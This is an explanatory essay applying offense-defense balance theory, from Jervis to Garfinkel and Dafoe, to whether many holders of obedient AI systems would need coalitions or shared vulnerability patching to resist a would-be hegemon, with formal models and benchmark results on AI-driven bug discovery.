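# The Offense-Defense Balance and Whether Dispersed AI Holders Need to Coordinate

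## The claim and the terms it uses

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war between states, compares the resources needed for an attack with those needed to defend against it. Political scientists took up the concept in the 1970s to explain why states fight more in some periods than in others. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied it to a world in which AI systems are very powerful, do what their owners tell them, and belong to a great many people, firms and governments. They ask whether a single owner could come to rule the rest, and whether the others could prevent this individually or would have to act together.

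A *holder* is a person, firm, group or state that controls its own AI system. An *obedient AI* reliably does what its holder wants, whether or not it is good. An *aspiring hegemon* is an actor that tries to gain lasting control over all the other holders.

The argument that ties the question to the offense-defense balance runs like this:

1. Many holders each have an obedient AI.
2. One actor, with an obedient AI of its own, tries to dominate the rest.
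3. Suppose that attack costs much more than defense (*defense dominance*). Each holder can then protect itself, whatever the others do. Nobody's safety depends on a joint effort, so there is no collective action problem, that is, no situation in which all would gain from such an effort but each has reason to leave it to others.
4. Suppose instead that attack costs less than defense (*offense dominance*). A holder that stands alone will lose to an attacker of its own size, and the holders can survive only by pooling their strength.
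5. Pooling has a price. Holders must bargain over who contributes what. Some will free ride on the efforts of the rest, and all of them have to worry that a partner will desert.
6. Dispersed AI is therefore a check on tyranny by itself if defense dominates. If offense dominates, it is a check only if a coalition forms and holds.

How much of this survives depends largely on what "costs more" means, and on what counts as acting together.

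### Why the answer matters

OpenAI has tied its plans to the hope that spreading AI widely will keep power dispersed. OpenAI's *Our principles* contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with one in which people hold that power in a decentralized way. The company prefers the second and wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds a security reason, which is that more of the world can help to build resilience if power is widely spread.

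A reader's comment on *The Alignment Trap*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, states the mechanism most plainly. It argues that defenders will also have AI after some delay, and that if capabilities grow gradually, the delay will matter little and defenders will outnumber attackers. But greater numbers help only if the defenders combine forces or the attacker has to fight everyone at once, so this version of the argument already depends on something like a coalition.

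The essay itself is gloomier. It mainly argues that controllable AI could remove a long-standing limit on tyranny, because even the harshest dictatorships have run up against human limits that perfectly loyal machines would not have. Another LessWrong post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious...*, similarly argues that past balances of power depended on rulers' need for the people they governed and on the limited information rulers had (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). It adds that broad access to AI that can invent new weapons and better AI is unlikely to stay stable. If these arguments about past limits on power are right, it matters much more whether holders can defend themselves. Even a qualified defense of giving everyone superintelligence, *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, calls the plan merely less bad than many others, and lists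 among its problems that bad actors could do catastrophic damage if attack is easier than defense.

Someone whose AI runs on a provider's servers, and whose provider can alter it or switch it off, is not a holder in the sense above. If that provider is the aspiring hegemon, a billion such users may offer very little resistance, and no offense-defense balance can fix that. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that OpenAI's chief executive speaks of access for users but does not offer competing providers as an alternative, so the company could remain a central provider while describing itself as a force for decentralization.

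### From the security dilemma to a ratio

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the best-known account of the balance, starts from the observation that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it wants only to be left alone. This is the *security dilemma*. Bars on the windows protect a house without threatening the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do so could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade.

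According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and whether offense or defense has the advantage. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has it when the reverse is true. When defense has a strong advantage, a state can make itself much more secure while making its neighbors only slightly less so.

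"Easier" is vague, and Jervis split it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the blow. The answers often favor the same side, but they don't have to. A flaw in widely used software may be cheap to repair, which favors the defender on spending, while an attacker still gains a great deal by exploiting the flaw before the repair arrives.

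The argument about AI holders depends mainly on spending, but timing affects whether a coalition could form soon enough. Jervis notes that where wars are quick, states have to recruit their allies in advance. Napoleon III entered the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 wrongly expecting to have plenty of time to bring Austria in on his side.

Later scholars turned the spending question into a ratio. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, describes the balance as the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define it in nearly the same way, as the ratio of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Both come down to what one may call the *attack ratio*:

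attack ratio = what the attacker must spend to succeed ÷ what the defender has spent

A ratio of 3:1 favors defense, and a ratio below 1:1 means offense dominance.

Lynn-Jones also imagined how one might measure the offense-defense balance. An army would give a defending commander a fixed sum to spend on any existing conventional weapons at current prices, and give the attacking commander larger and larger sums until the attacker won every exercise, or 70 or 90 percent of them. The balance is the ratio of the attacker's final sum to the defender's, so it depends on how sure of winning the attacker wants to be. It may also change with the amount both sides spend, so modelers often replace the single number with a contest success function, a formula that gives the expected result of an attack from what each side has invested.

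The historical literature uses these terms more loosely. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) holds that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he calls any period in which attack is easier than usual "offense dominant". An era with an attack ratio of 1.5:1 could qualify, although attack still costs more than defense. He cares about such cases because shifts in the balance of forces matter more when attack is easier. Suppose the balance between two states swings from 2:1 in favor of one to 2:1 in favor of the other. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage, the swing hardly matters, because neither state can conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the swing changes which state can conquer the other.

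Van Evera counts defensive alliances as part of the offense-defense balance, which would make the argument about AI circular. On his definition, a world could be defense dominant because its members had formed good alliances, so its defense dominance would not show that they could do without them. Lynn-Jones reports a related complaint from critics that so broad a definition is close to tautological. Determining whether AI holders need allies therefore requires a measure of the balance that excludes alliances.

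### Balance and size

The attack ratio measures the resources an attack requires, relative to the defender's, but not the resources the attacker has. The argument is weakest where it leaves this out. Jervis himself claimed that aggression becomes next to impossible if the defense has enough of an advantage *and* the states are roughly equal in size. An aspiring hegemon may well be much larger than the holders it threatens.

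At an attack ratio of 3:1, where attack costs three times as much as defense, a holder with a budget of 1 can withstand any attacker that spends less than 3 on it. A hegemon that spends 10 will still win. Four such holders could withstand anything below 12 if they could pool everything they have in a common defense. A lone holder is therefore safe only where the attack ratio exceeds the hegemon's resources divided by its own, and "defense dominance" in the third step of the argument has to mean at least that. A ratio slightly above 1:1 would protect equals from each other but do little to protect much smaller holders from a hegemon. A holder with enough resources can be safe even where attack costs less than defense. At a ratio of 1:2, where attack costs half as much, a holder with a budget of 10 is safe from an attacker with 4.

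Small holders' disadvantage in resources matters less for two reasons. First, the hegemon has to subdue all of them, and it can't use the same resources against each, at least if it must fight them at the same time. If it can instead take them one by one and add each victim's resources to its own, their numbers protect them less, though Van Evera argues that gains accumulate in this way mostly when conquest is easy. Second, a holder can deter an attack without being unbeatable. Jervis notes that weak states can deter strong ones by making the losses from conquest exceed the gains, and he compares the fortifications of some periods to the pistol in the American West, the "great equalizer".

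### Which attack, by whom, for what

The offense-defense balance depends on who is attacking and what they want to achieve, so it makes little sense to speak of the balance in general. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about conquest, but as Jervis adds, the Germans knew that the British fleet could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

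Lynn-Jones sorts the literature's definitions of the offense-defense balance into four kinds. They range from a single worldwide value set by technology to a value that exists only between two particular states and depends on how skillfully they use their forces. He advised against looking for a single balance. That advice seems sound for AI holders, who would include both governments with armies and people with a laptop.

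*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates biology as strongly offense dominant at present and cyber as moderately so, with large-scale information unclear and physical defense dependent on context. These estimates are speculative. The post's more useful point is that if an attacker can win in any one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, then good defenses in the other domains do not help, so an average across domains would be misleading.

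The words "enough for a takeover" matter because taking over the world is a different objective from destroying it. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* is about destruction. It raises the concern that cheap and enormously destructive weapons will let a few people ruin the world, and concludes that letting AI spread is itself the danger. But a weapon can be very effective for killing people and of little use for governing the survivors, so a low attack ratio for destruction does not establish a low ratio for takeover. The two objectives are still related, since someone who can credibly threaten ruin may be able to extort obedience.

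### A coalition, or coordination of some other kind

The argument goes from "holders need no coalition" to "holders have no collective action problem" as if they were the same claim. A *coalition* is a group of holders that commit their strength to resisting an opponent. Holders may also need to coordinate without making such a commitment. For example, somebody has to write and distribute software patches, and people who want to exchange encrypted messages have to agree on a standard. *Shared defense* is protection of this sort, which serves many holders once anyone provides it.

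Jervis wrote that if states cannot conquer each other, the lack of a common authority no longer forces them to put self-preservation first, but it still "presents problems of collective goods in a number of areas". For AI holders, these problems may extend to defense itself, because shared work can be the reason defense takes few resources. A holder that installs a patch with little effort is relying on whoever found and repaired the flaw. Without that shared work, the same holder might face a much lower attack ratio.

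A lone defender also relies on others to enforce the law. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* stresses that a defensive AI has to stay within the law, while an attacker's AI can spread to any server it can break into. Shutting down the attacker's machines without their owner's consent would probably be a job for the police. *Multipolar civilisation depends on maintaining an attacker's...*, a LessWrong post, argues that dispersed power could be stable in a defense-dominant world. Much of its case depends on attackers expecting to be detected and punished, which requires someone to punish them.

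Still, shared defense is usually easier to arrange than a coalition. Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain why coalitions are hard. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. If one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Suspicion alone can therefore ruin the hunt, most likely when the hunters are starving, because a man who will die unless he eats today will take the rabbit. States also cannot bind their successors, so a loyal ally may not stay loyal. A patch avoids most of these problems because one supplier can release it without anyone's promise, and a holder who installs it is safer even if the neighbors do not.

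The hunger in the stag hunt corresponds to offense dominance, which scholars expect to affect cooperation in different ways. According to Lynn-Jones, the theory predicts that alliances form faster and more tightly when offense has the advantage, because small shifts in power then matter more. Van Evera expects states in the same conditions to bargain harder and to break agreements sooner, since they gain more by cheating. He also expects them to demand stricter verification while becoming more secretive themselves. Both could be true, in which case holders would want allies most when they had the least reason to trust them.

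Where defense is strong, agreement should be easier to reach and matter less. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe on its island and could wait until an aggressor had shown itself, so it favored a loose system of consultation among the powers. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and wanted a tight one. But strong defenses, or a belief in them, can also tempt states into *buck-passing*, which means leaving others to stop a common threat, as happened in Europe before 1939. This can happen even if all the holders are right about the attack ratio and wrong only about how large the hegemon will become while they wait.

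## Formal models of attack and defense as spending grows

A single attack ratio fully describes a conflict only if it stays the same however much the two sides spend. If $3 million of attack just offsets $1 million of defense, then $6 million would have to just offset $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, pointed out that Lynn-Jones's definition assumes this, and modeled ground invasions and the hunt for unknown software flaws without the assumption. In both cases, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Their models also contain a level of defense beyond which the attacker's size stops mattering, which bears on whether a small holder can defend itself alone.

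### Two ways to measure the balance

The starting point is a contest success function:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's investment, and E[S] is the attacker's expected success. Success might be territory taken, flaws discovered or simply a win. Investment might be measured in money or in units of capability, such as military divisions or search effort.

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive two measures from this function. *Ratio-for-success* is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves a given result. The figures below use its inverse, the attack ratio. *Success-from-a-ratio* is the success the attacker can expect at a given ratio between the two investments, such as when they are equal. Both measures may change as D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term offensive-then-defensive scaling for cases where attack gets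 easier up to some level of investment and harder beyond it.

### Ten flaws in a program

A *zero day* is a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the developers and users do not. Suppose a program contains N flaws and each unit of effort finds one of them. Attacker and defender search independently and at random. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed:

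E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share the defender has missed. The minimums are there because neither side can find more flaws than exist.

With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender's effort | Unknown flaws for an attacker of equal effort | Unknown flaws for an attacker of effort 10 or more | Effort needed to expect one unknown flaw | Attack ratio for one flaw |
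|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8 | 1.25 | 0.63:1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4:1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.63:1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 1.1:1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | no effort is enough | unlimited |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaw, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both search more, they find more of the same flaws, until the defender has found them all. The same program is therefore offense dominant at a defensive effort of 2, more so at 5, and impossible to attack in this way at 10. Whether cyber offense is dominant here depends on how much the defender spends.

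The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed falls gradually, but the attacker's chance of having at least one does not. Suppose there are ten flaws, and each side finds one at random per unit of effort. At 8 units each, the attacker has no usable flaw only if it found the same eight as the defender, a 1 in 45 chance. At 9 units each, it still has a 90 percent chance of having found the one flaw the defender missed. If a single flaw is enough for a break-in, the defender gains very little from its effort until it has found nearly all the flaws.

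Attackers often need more than one flaw. *The zero-days are numbered*, an essay by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, explains that attackers try to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox that isolates each website. When defenses are layered like this, partial coverage protects much more than the calculation above suggests.

### Ten points on a border

The invasion model has the same structure. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which. Crowding limits the force each side can usefully put at one point to one unit. The attacker needs a local advantage of 2:1 to break through. The force that gets through at a point is the attacking force there minus twice the defending force, or zero if that is negative.

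The defender does best by spreading its force evenly. The attacker can put at most one unit at any point, and does best by putting a full unit at as many points as it can. With one unit on each side, the defender has 0.1 at every point, which stops 0.2 units of attack, so 0.8 units get through at the one point attacked. With two units each, the attacker strikes two points and gets 0.6 through at each, for a total of 1.2. With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point, which is enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

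The Second World War offers examples of both limits on the attacker. France didn't extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. At Normandy, the Allies used deception to make the Germans spread their forces thinly, but Sword Beach became congested, a sign that the Allies were landing close to the maximum force it could handle.

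The local advantage still matters because it determines how many units the defender needs to cover the whole front. At 2:1 the defender needs five, and at 3:1, the traditional rule of thumb for ground combat, it needs about 3.3.

The model leaves out reinforcements, differences in terrain and realistic casualties. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable adjustments, and that Biddle and colleagues also found it in a 1991 model with several dozen parameters.

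### When the pattern appears

Four conditions are together sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it could also arise without all of them:

1. If the defender covers a route of attack as fully as possible, attacks along that route achieve almost nothing (*local defense superiority*).
2. Above some level of investment, the defender covers every route that fully (*defensive saturation*).
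3. At some lower level, the attacker is likely to find a route that it covers much better than the defender does (*gap exploitation*).
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on at least one (*aggregative success*).

Saturation is the condition most likely to fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it holds for missile defense but think it may hold for drone swarms. If it fails while the other three conditions hold, more investment on both sides may keep helping the attacker.

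The framework also applies only when an existing kind of force grows, not when a new kind arrives. Garfinkel and Dafoe draw this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019). The first dreadnought was a new kind of warship, while the race between Britain and Germany to build more of them was growth. AI that finds familiar kinds of flaw faster is also growth. But if AI uncovered kinds of flaw that nobody had looked for, N would jump, and a defender who thought they had finished would be wrong. Mozilla doesn't expect this. Its team has seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argues that people can still reason about software like Firefox because they designed it in modules.

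### What saturation would do for a small holder

Once defense is saturated, an attacker gains nothing, however large it is. A holder that has found all ten flaws is as safe from an attacker of effort 10,000 as from one of effort 10, and five units on the border stop an army of any size. A lone holder needs an attack ratio greater than the hegemon's resource advantage, and saturation ensures this however large that advantage is.

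The holder has to reach an absolute level of search effort, so it doesn't need to match the hegemon's spending. This is much better for the weak than any fixed ratio. At a fixed ratio of 3:1, a holder with a hundredth of the hegemon's resources stays exposed no matter how rich both become. If the holder instead needs ten units of search effort, it can afford them once AI makes search cheap enough.

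Below saturation, the attacker's size still matters. If a defender can afford only 2 units of effort, an attacker of equal size can exploit 1.6 flaws the defender doesn't know about, and a hegemon can exploit 8. On the border, four defending units let 0.8 units through from an army of four and 2 from an army of ten. The attacker's advantage in finding flaws is limited, since effort beyond 10 units uncovers no more of them.

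The middle range is dangerous because both sides' capabilities grow together. A hegemon that has already found all ten flaws can't improve, so every flaw a small holder repairs makes that holder safer. In the middle range, small holders therefore have most to fear from attackers about as weak as themselves, whose capabilities are rising with their own.

### A stock of flaws that doesn't stay fixed

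The software model assumes that no new flaws appear while the two sides search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the framework to poorly resourced organizations, notes that any unchanging system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. But few systems stay unchanged. The same paper reports Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably create more products to defend, and more complex ones, though it may also help people design safer ones. Mozilla is confident that defects are finite and that defenders can find them all, but warns in a footnote that AI-written code could make bugs more complex faster than bug-finding tools improve.

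In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) analyze how well repeated search and repair can protect AI systems, where an attack may be a malicious prompt, a long conversation or a document with hidden instructions. Their results apply directly to a holder's own AI, which is part of what the holder must defend. They assume that each remaining attack has at least a chance ε of being discovered in each round, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. If there are N possible attacks, the chance that any is left after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks toward zero as t grows. With 1,000 attacks and a 5 percent chance of discovering each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99 percent sure of having covered them all. With 10,000 attacks, only 277 rounds are enough.

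This seemingly encouraging result depends on every attack having that 5 percent chance in every round. If the defender instead tests one attack per round at random, testing all ten takes about 29 rounds on average, including ten spent waiting for the last one. In the Garfinkel-Dafoe model, the same job takes only ten units because there are no diminishing returns. Repairs that each fix a whole family of attacks reduce the number of rounds. If the ten attacks fall into two families of five, the average drops to three rounds.

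When the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the AI accepts longer and longer inputs, the defender can still eventually cover any particular attack, but it may never have covered all of them at once. A holder therefore can't count on reaching saturation and staying there.

New flaws also make the hegemon's size matter again, because attacker and defender race to find each one. In the model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi et al., 2026), an attacker who finds flaws at rate a finds a new flaw before a defender who finds them at rate d with probability a / (a + d). The defender loses half of these races against an equal, and ten out of eleven against a hegemon that searches ten times as fast. The formula omits one advantage for the developer, who can search new code before anyone outside has seen it. How far a small holder can ignore the hegemon's size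 may depend largely on how many flaws survive that first search.

Two queueing models appear to give opposite results for AI that speeds up attack and defense equally. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) quadrupled the rates of both attack and defense and found that the typical number of open flaws stayed the same. In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, doubling both sides' capabilities turned a stable situation into one with an infinite expected number of exploits per flaw.

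This result comes from a model in which attackers attract further attackers to a flaw until someone patches it. The expected number of exploits is finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's discovery rate and its spare patching capacity, which is its patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive. In the baseline case, attackers grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, so each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. After the doubling, the figures are 0.55, 0.50 and 1.20. Spare patching capacity still exceeds attacker growth, but the discovery rate no longer does, so the expected number of exploits is infinite.

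The teams disagree because they doubled or quadrupled different quantities. Cosandal and colleagues kept two rates fixed, the arrival of new flaws and the speed at which an attacker finishes its exploit and leaves. If those rates doubled as well, everything would happen twice as fast, and the formula would again give 34. An equal speed-up is therefore harmless if it covers every rate, which seems unlikely in practice. The infinite average comes from the rare flaws that stay open for a very long time, so it doesn't mean that every flaw causes a disaster. It disappears in the team's alternative model, in which attackers lose interest.

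Attackers and defenders may not speed up equally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, but notes that critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to assure their quality, a constraint attackers don't have. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, AI on the attacking side alone substantially enlarges the attack surface.

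### Attackers and defenders with the same AI

The software model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI, their discoveries should overlap more, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap favors the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides find flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker who matches the defender's effort would find no flaws that the defender had missed at any level of spending, instead of 2.5 at an effort of 5.

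But overlap between the flaws each side finds protects defenders least against the largest attackers. An attacker of effort 10 facing a defender of effort 5 is left with five flaws to exploit whether their discoveries overlap perfectly or not at all, because the attacker finds every flaw either way. Similar AI would therefore protect equals from each other much better than it would protect small holders from a hegemon.

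Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, have seen a lot of overlap in the reports they receive. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), said that duplicate reports, which "never happened before", had become daily. A maintainer who signs as greg k-h (2026) reported that different groups were submitting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote of "enormous duplication", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

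Controlled comparisons give a more mixed picture:

- Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 AI setups on one production codebase, a gateway for language models. Only 14.3 percent of the 265 confirmed flaws turned up with just one model. Yet no setup found more than 60.4 percent of them in two runs.
- Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, gave ten cheap models the files containing 95 flaws that another AI had already discovered. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found 11. Most of the 21 were in web languages, while nine of the 11 were in C, the language of much basic infrastructure.
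- Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, had seven models search twelve Windows components without source code. The models found 70 distinct flaws that still worked on a build nine months newer, and only 16 of these turned up with more than one model.

Overlap thus seems to be high for easy flaws and low for hard ones. The Linux reports are consistent with this, since a list that receives many reports a day will contain duplicates even if most hard flaws have only one discoverer or none. Whether a defender reaches saturation depends on the hard flaws, and the assumption of independent discovery may be closest to true for those.

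A hegemon with a better private model might also find flaws that nobody else's AI can. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three other models on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, giving each model three attempts per flaw. One model rediscovered three of the flaws, another rediscovered one, and the third rediscovered none. Six flaws are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a model that missed a flaw in three attempts might still find it with more.

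The Windows experiment also gives some idea of how far today's defenders are from saturation. Microsoft later patched 228 flaws that were present in the tested build, and the seven models together had found 58 of them. Their runs cost only about $26,000 in total, so a serious defender could go much further. The best model, GPT-6 Sol, found 22 new flaws in the middle third of its budget and 43 in the last third, so its rate of discovery was still rising. Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1 in successive thirds of its budget. A defender using only Grok might have concluded that the components had few flaws left, when Grok had just nearly reached the limit of what it could find. Models also missed flaws in code they had inspected. In 77 of the 110 cases in which a model found one of these still-working flaws, another model had already inspected the same function and never reported a flaw there.

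### More than one round

In the basic model, finding a flaw is the same as fixing it, and everything happens at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but say they haven't explored this in depth. Real repairs take time, and before they're finished, attackers can exploit the flaws. When Mozilla announced that AI had helped it fix 271 Firefox flaws in one release, Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agreed that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

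Time also gives a holder a way to be safe without covering everything. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan let the defender choose its speeds first and the attacker decide afterward how hard to search. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds a flaw before any break-in, and μ the rate at which it repairs the damage after one. The attacker gains v for each unit of time inside, pays c per unit of search effort, and finds flaws at rate r per unit of effort. It then does best not to attack at all if

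m × μ ≥ v × r / c

The attacker's total wealth doesn't appear in this condition, so a hegemon that treats each break-in as an investment would leave a holder alone once the expected return was too low. But better AI makes the condition harder to meet. If it halves the attacker's cost of searching, the defender has to double one of its speeds or raise both by about 41 percent. An actor that wants lasting control of everyone may also put a very high value on getting in. If one flaw opens the systems of a million holders who run the same software, v includes the value of breaking into all of them. And a rational holder might choose to remain vulnerable, because accepting some break-ins is sometimes cheaper than deterring them.

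### Who the defender is

Garfinkel and Dafoe define the attacker in the software model as any party trying to acquire zero days, and the defender as everyone with an interest in patching the flaws, taken together. D is therefore the combined effort of the developer, outside researchers, other companies and any users who search, as long as they report what they find. A holder protected by saturation may have contributed nothing to that effort.

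Suppose ten holders run the same program, which has ten flaws, and each can search enough to find one. If each keeps its finding private and repairs only its own copy, a large attacker can exploit the other nine flaws in every copy. If they share their findings but search at random, they find about 6.5 different flaws on average, because some find the same one. If they also divide up the code so that nobody repeats another's work, they find all ten and are all safe from an attacker of any size, without any of them spending more. Mixing AI models also avoids some of the duplication. Simecek and colleagues found that twelve scans split among three cheap models uncovered 70 of their 95 flaws for $66, while four scans with the best single model uncovered 65 for $128.

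One developer with enough money could find and repair all ten flaws in its own program without a coalition. But any holder that could not afford the whole search alone would depend on shared defense, so the claim that each holder can protect itself whatever the others do would fail for that holder.

Some parties who could contribute to defense may also prefer not to. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* models two states that can either report a software flaw to its maker, which protects everyone, or keep it secret for use in attacks, which leaves them exposed to it too. In both versions of the game, at least one state has an incentive to keep the flaw secret, across a range of assumptions about how likely others are to rediscover it. That state's effort to find flaws belongs in A, even if the state doesn't want to dominate anyone.

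## Formal models of when a holder needs allies

Garfinkel and Dafoe model one attacker and one defender, so their results don't show how much a holder gains from having allies. The gain depends on how many holders there are, how large the hegemon is compared with each of them, and how many it can attack at once.

Suppose a hegemon with 60 units of resources faces ten holders with 4 units each, or 40 in total. Suppose also that the attack ratio stays the same at every level of spending, that an attacker with enough resources always wins, and that allies can put everything they have into a common defense. These crude assumptions make it easy to see which facts matter.

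### How many allies are enough

If the hegemon can concentrate on one victim, it brings 60 units against 4. The victim survives alone only if the attack ratio is above 60/4, or 15:1. A coalition of k holders has 4k units, so it survives if

attack ratio × 4k > 60

At 5:1, three members can withstand the hegemon only if it has fewer than 60 units, so they narrowly fail. Four members can withstand it if it has fewer than 80.

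| Attack ratio | Smallest coalition that survives |
|---|---|
| Above 15:1 | No allies needed |
| 10:1 | 2 |
| 5:1 | 4 |
| 3:1 | 6 |
| 2:1 | 8 |
| 1.5:1 or below | Even all ten fail |

Allies determine whether a holder survives at attack-to-defense ratios between 1.5:1 and 15:1, a range in which attack always takes more resources than defense. In this example, a coalition is useless in the offense-dominant world, where the original argument said it was needed, because the hegemon outweighs everyone else combined. If the hegemon had 20 units instead, a lone holder would need a ratio above 5:1 to survive, while all ten together would survive at any ratio above 1:2. A coalition can succeed where attack takes fewer resources than defense only if the hegemon is smaller than the rest combined.

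Real allies can rarely commit all their strength. If each can send only half to the member under attack, a coalition at 5:1 needs six members instead of four, and all ten together fail below about 2.7:1.

Now suppose the hegemon has to attack all ten holders at once, perhaps because the others would use any warning to put themselves out of reach. It can use only 6 units against each, so every holder survives alone above 1.5:1, the same threshold as for the full coalition. The holders are as safe as they would be in a perfect alliance, without having to agree to anything. If the hegemon must attack three at a time, the threshold for a lone holder is 5:1. Whether holders need allies therefore depends heavily on whether a would-be hegemon can attack them in sequence, which has little to do with how much force an attack requires.

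### Attrition, and why it may not apply to software

Conquest usually uses up some of the attacker's strength. At 3:1, taking one holder requires 12 units. If each conquest uses up all 12, the hegemon has nothing left after taking five holders, and the other five survive even though no holder helped another.

This gives every holder a reason to want the others attacked first. A unit lent to the first victim uses up 3 of the hegemon's units, as it would have at home, but lending it leaves the lender easier to conquer. Buck-passing is therefore rational for a holder that expects to be attacked late, but it is a mistake for any holder that turns out to be attacked early.

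A coalition of six would stop the hegemon at 3:1, and the hegemon has the 48 units needed to conquer the four holders outside it. Outsiders therefore can't free-ride on this coalition, and each has good reason to join. But the hegemon can also offer to spare one of the six if it leaves. The remaining five have 20 units, and the hegemon can conquer them only by using all 60 of its own. This offer is more believable than such offers usually are, because the hegemon would have no units left to attack the holder it spared.

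If the hegemon captures each victim's 4 units intact, it loses a net 8 units per conquest and takes seven holders before it runs out. At an attack ratio of 1:1 or below, it captures at least as many units as it loses in each conquest, so it never runs out. The line between offense and defense dominance therefore matters here in a way it did not for the coalition thresholds.

All this assumes that effort spent attacking one holder can't be reused against another. That is true of a tank division, which can't attack two countries on the same day, but not of a working software exploit. If 12 units of effort produce an exploit for software that all ten holders run, the hegemon can use it on all ten with little more effort than attacking one would take, so a holder gains nothing by waiting for the others to exhaust the hegemon.

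Copying also removes the protection that holders get when the hegemon attacks them all at once. The hegemon no longer has to divide its 60 units into ten parts of 6. It can put all 60 into one tool and use it against every holder, so a lone holder again needs more than 15:1.

Defenders can copy their work too. If the ten holders share what they find and avoid duplicating one another's searches, each benefits from 40 units of defensive effort, and the threshold again falls to 1.5:1. Sharing fixes thus has the same effect against attacks of this kind as a military coalition has against other kinds.

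A copied attack does wear out in one way, because a victim may notice it and warn the others. Suppose each use carries a one-in-five chance of exposure, and exposure prevents further use. A hegemon that attacks ten holders one at a time will break into about 4.5 of them on average. It can break into all ten if it strikes them before anyone reports the attack, or if the victims keep quiet. Attrition in software therefore depends on cooperation among the victims, unlike attrition in land war.

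### Hirshleifer's condition for many rivals to coexist

In the example, an attacker either wins completely or fails completely. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, studied contests in which rivals gain and lose shares. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources with no authority above them. His examples include international struggles for resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and the territorial behavior of animals. He stresses that such a system can be orderly and stable, and asks when it breaks down.

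Each rival divides its resources R between productive effort E and fighting effort F. Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, writes this as R = aE + bF, where a and b are the costs of each kind of effort. Rival i's share of what they are fighting over is

share of i = F_i^m / (F_1^m + F_2^m + … + F_N^m)

The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of fighting. A rival that fights twice as hard as another gets 2^m times as much, which is about 1.4 times as much at m = 0.5 and four times at m = 2.

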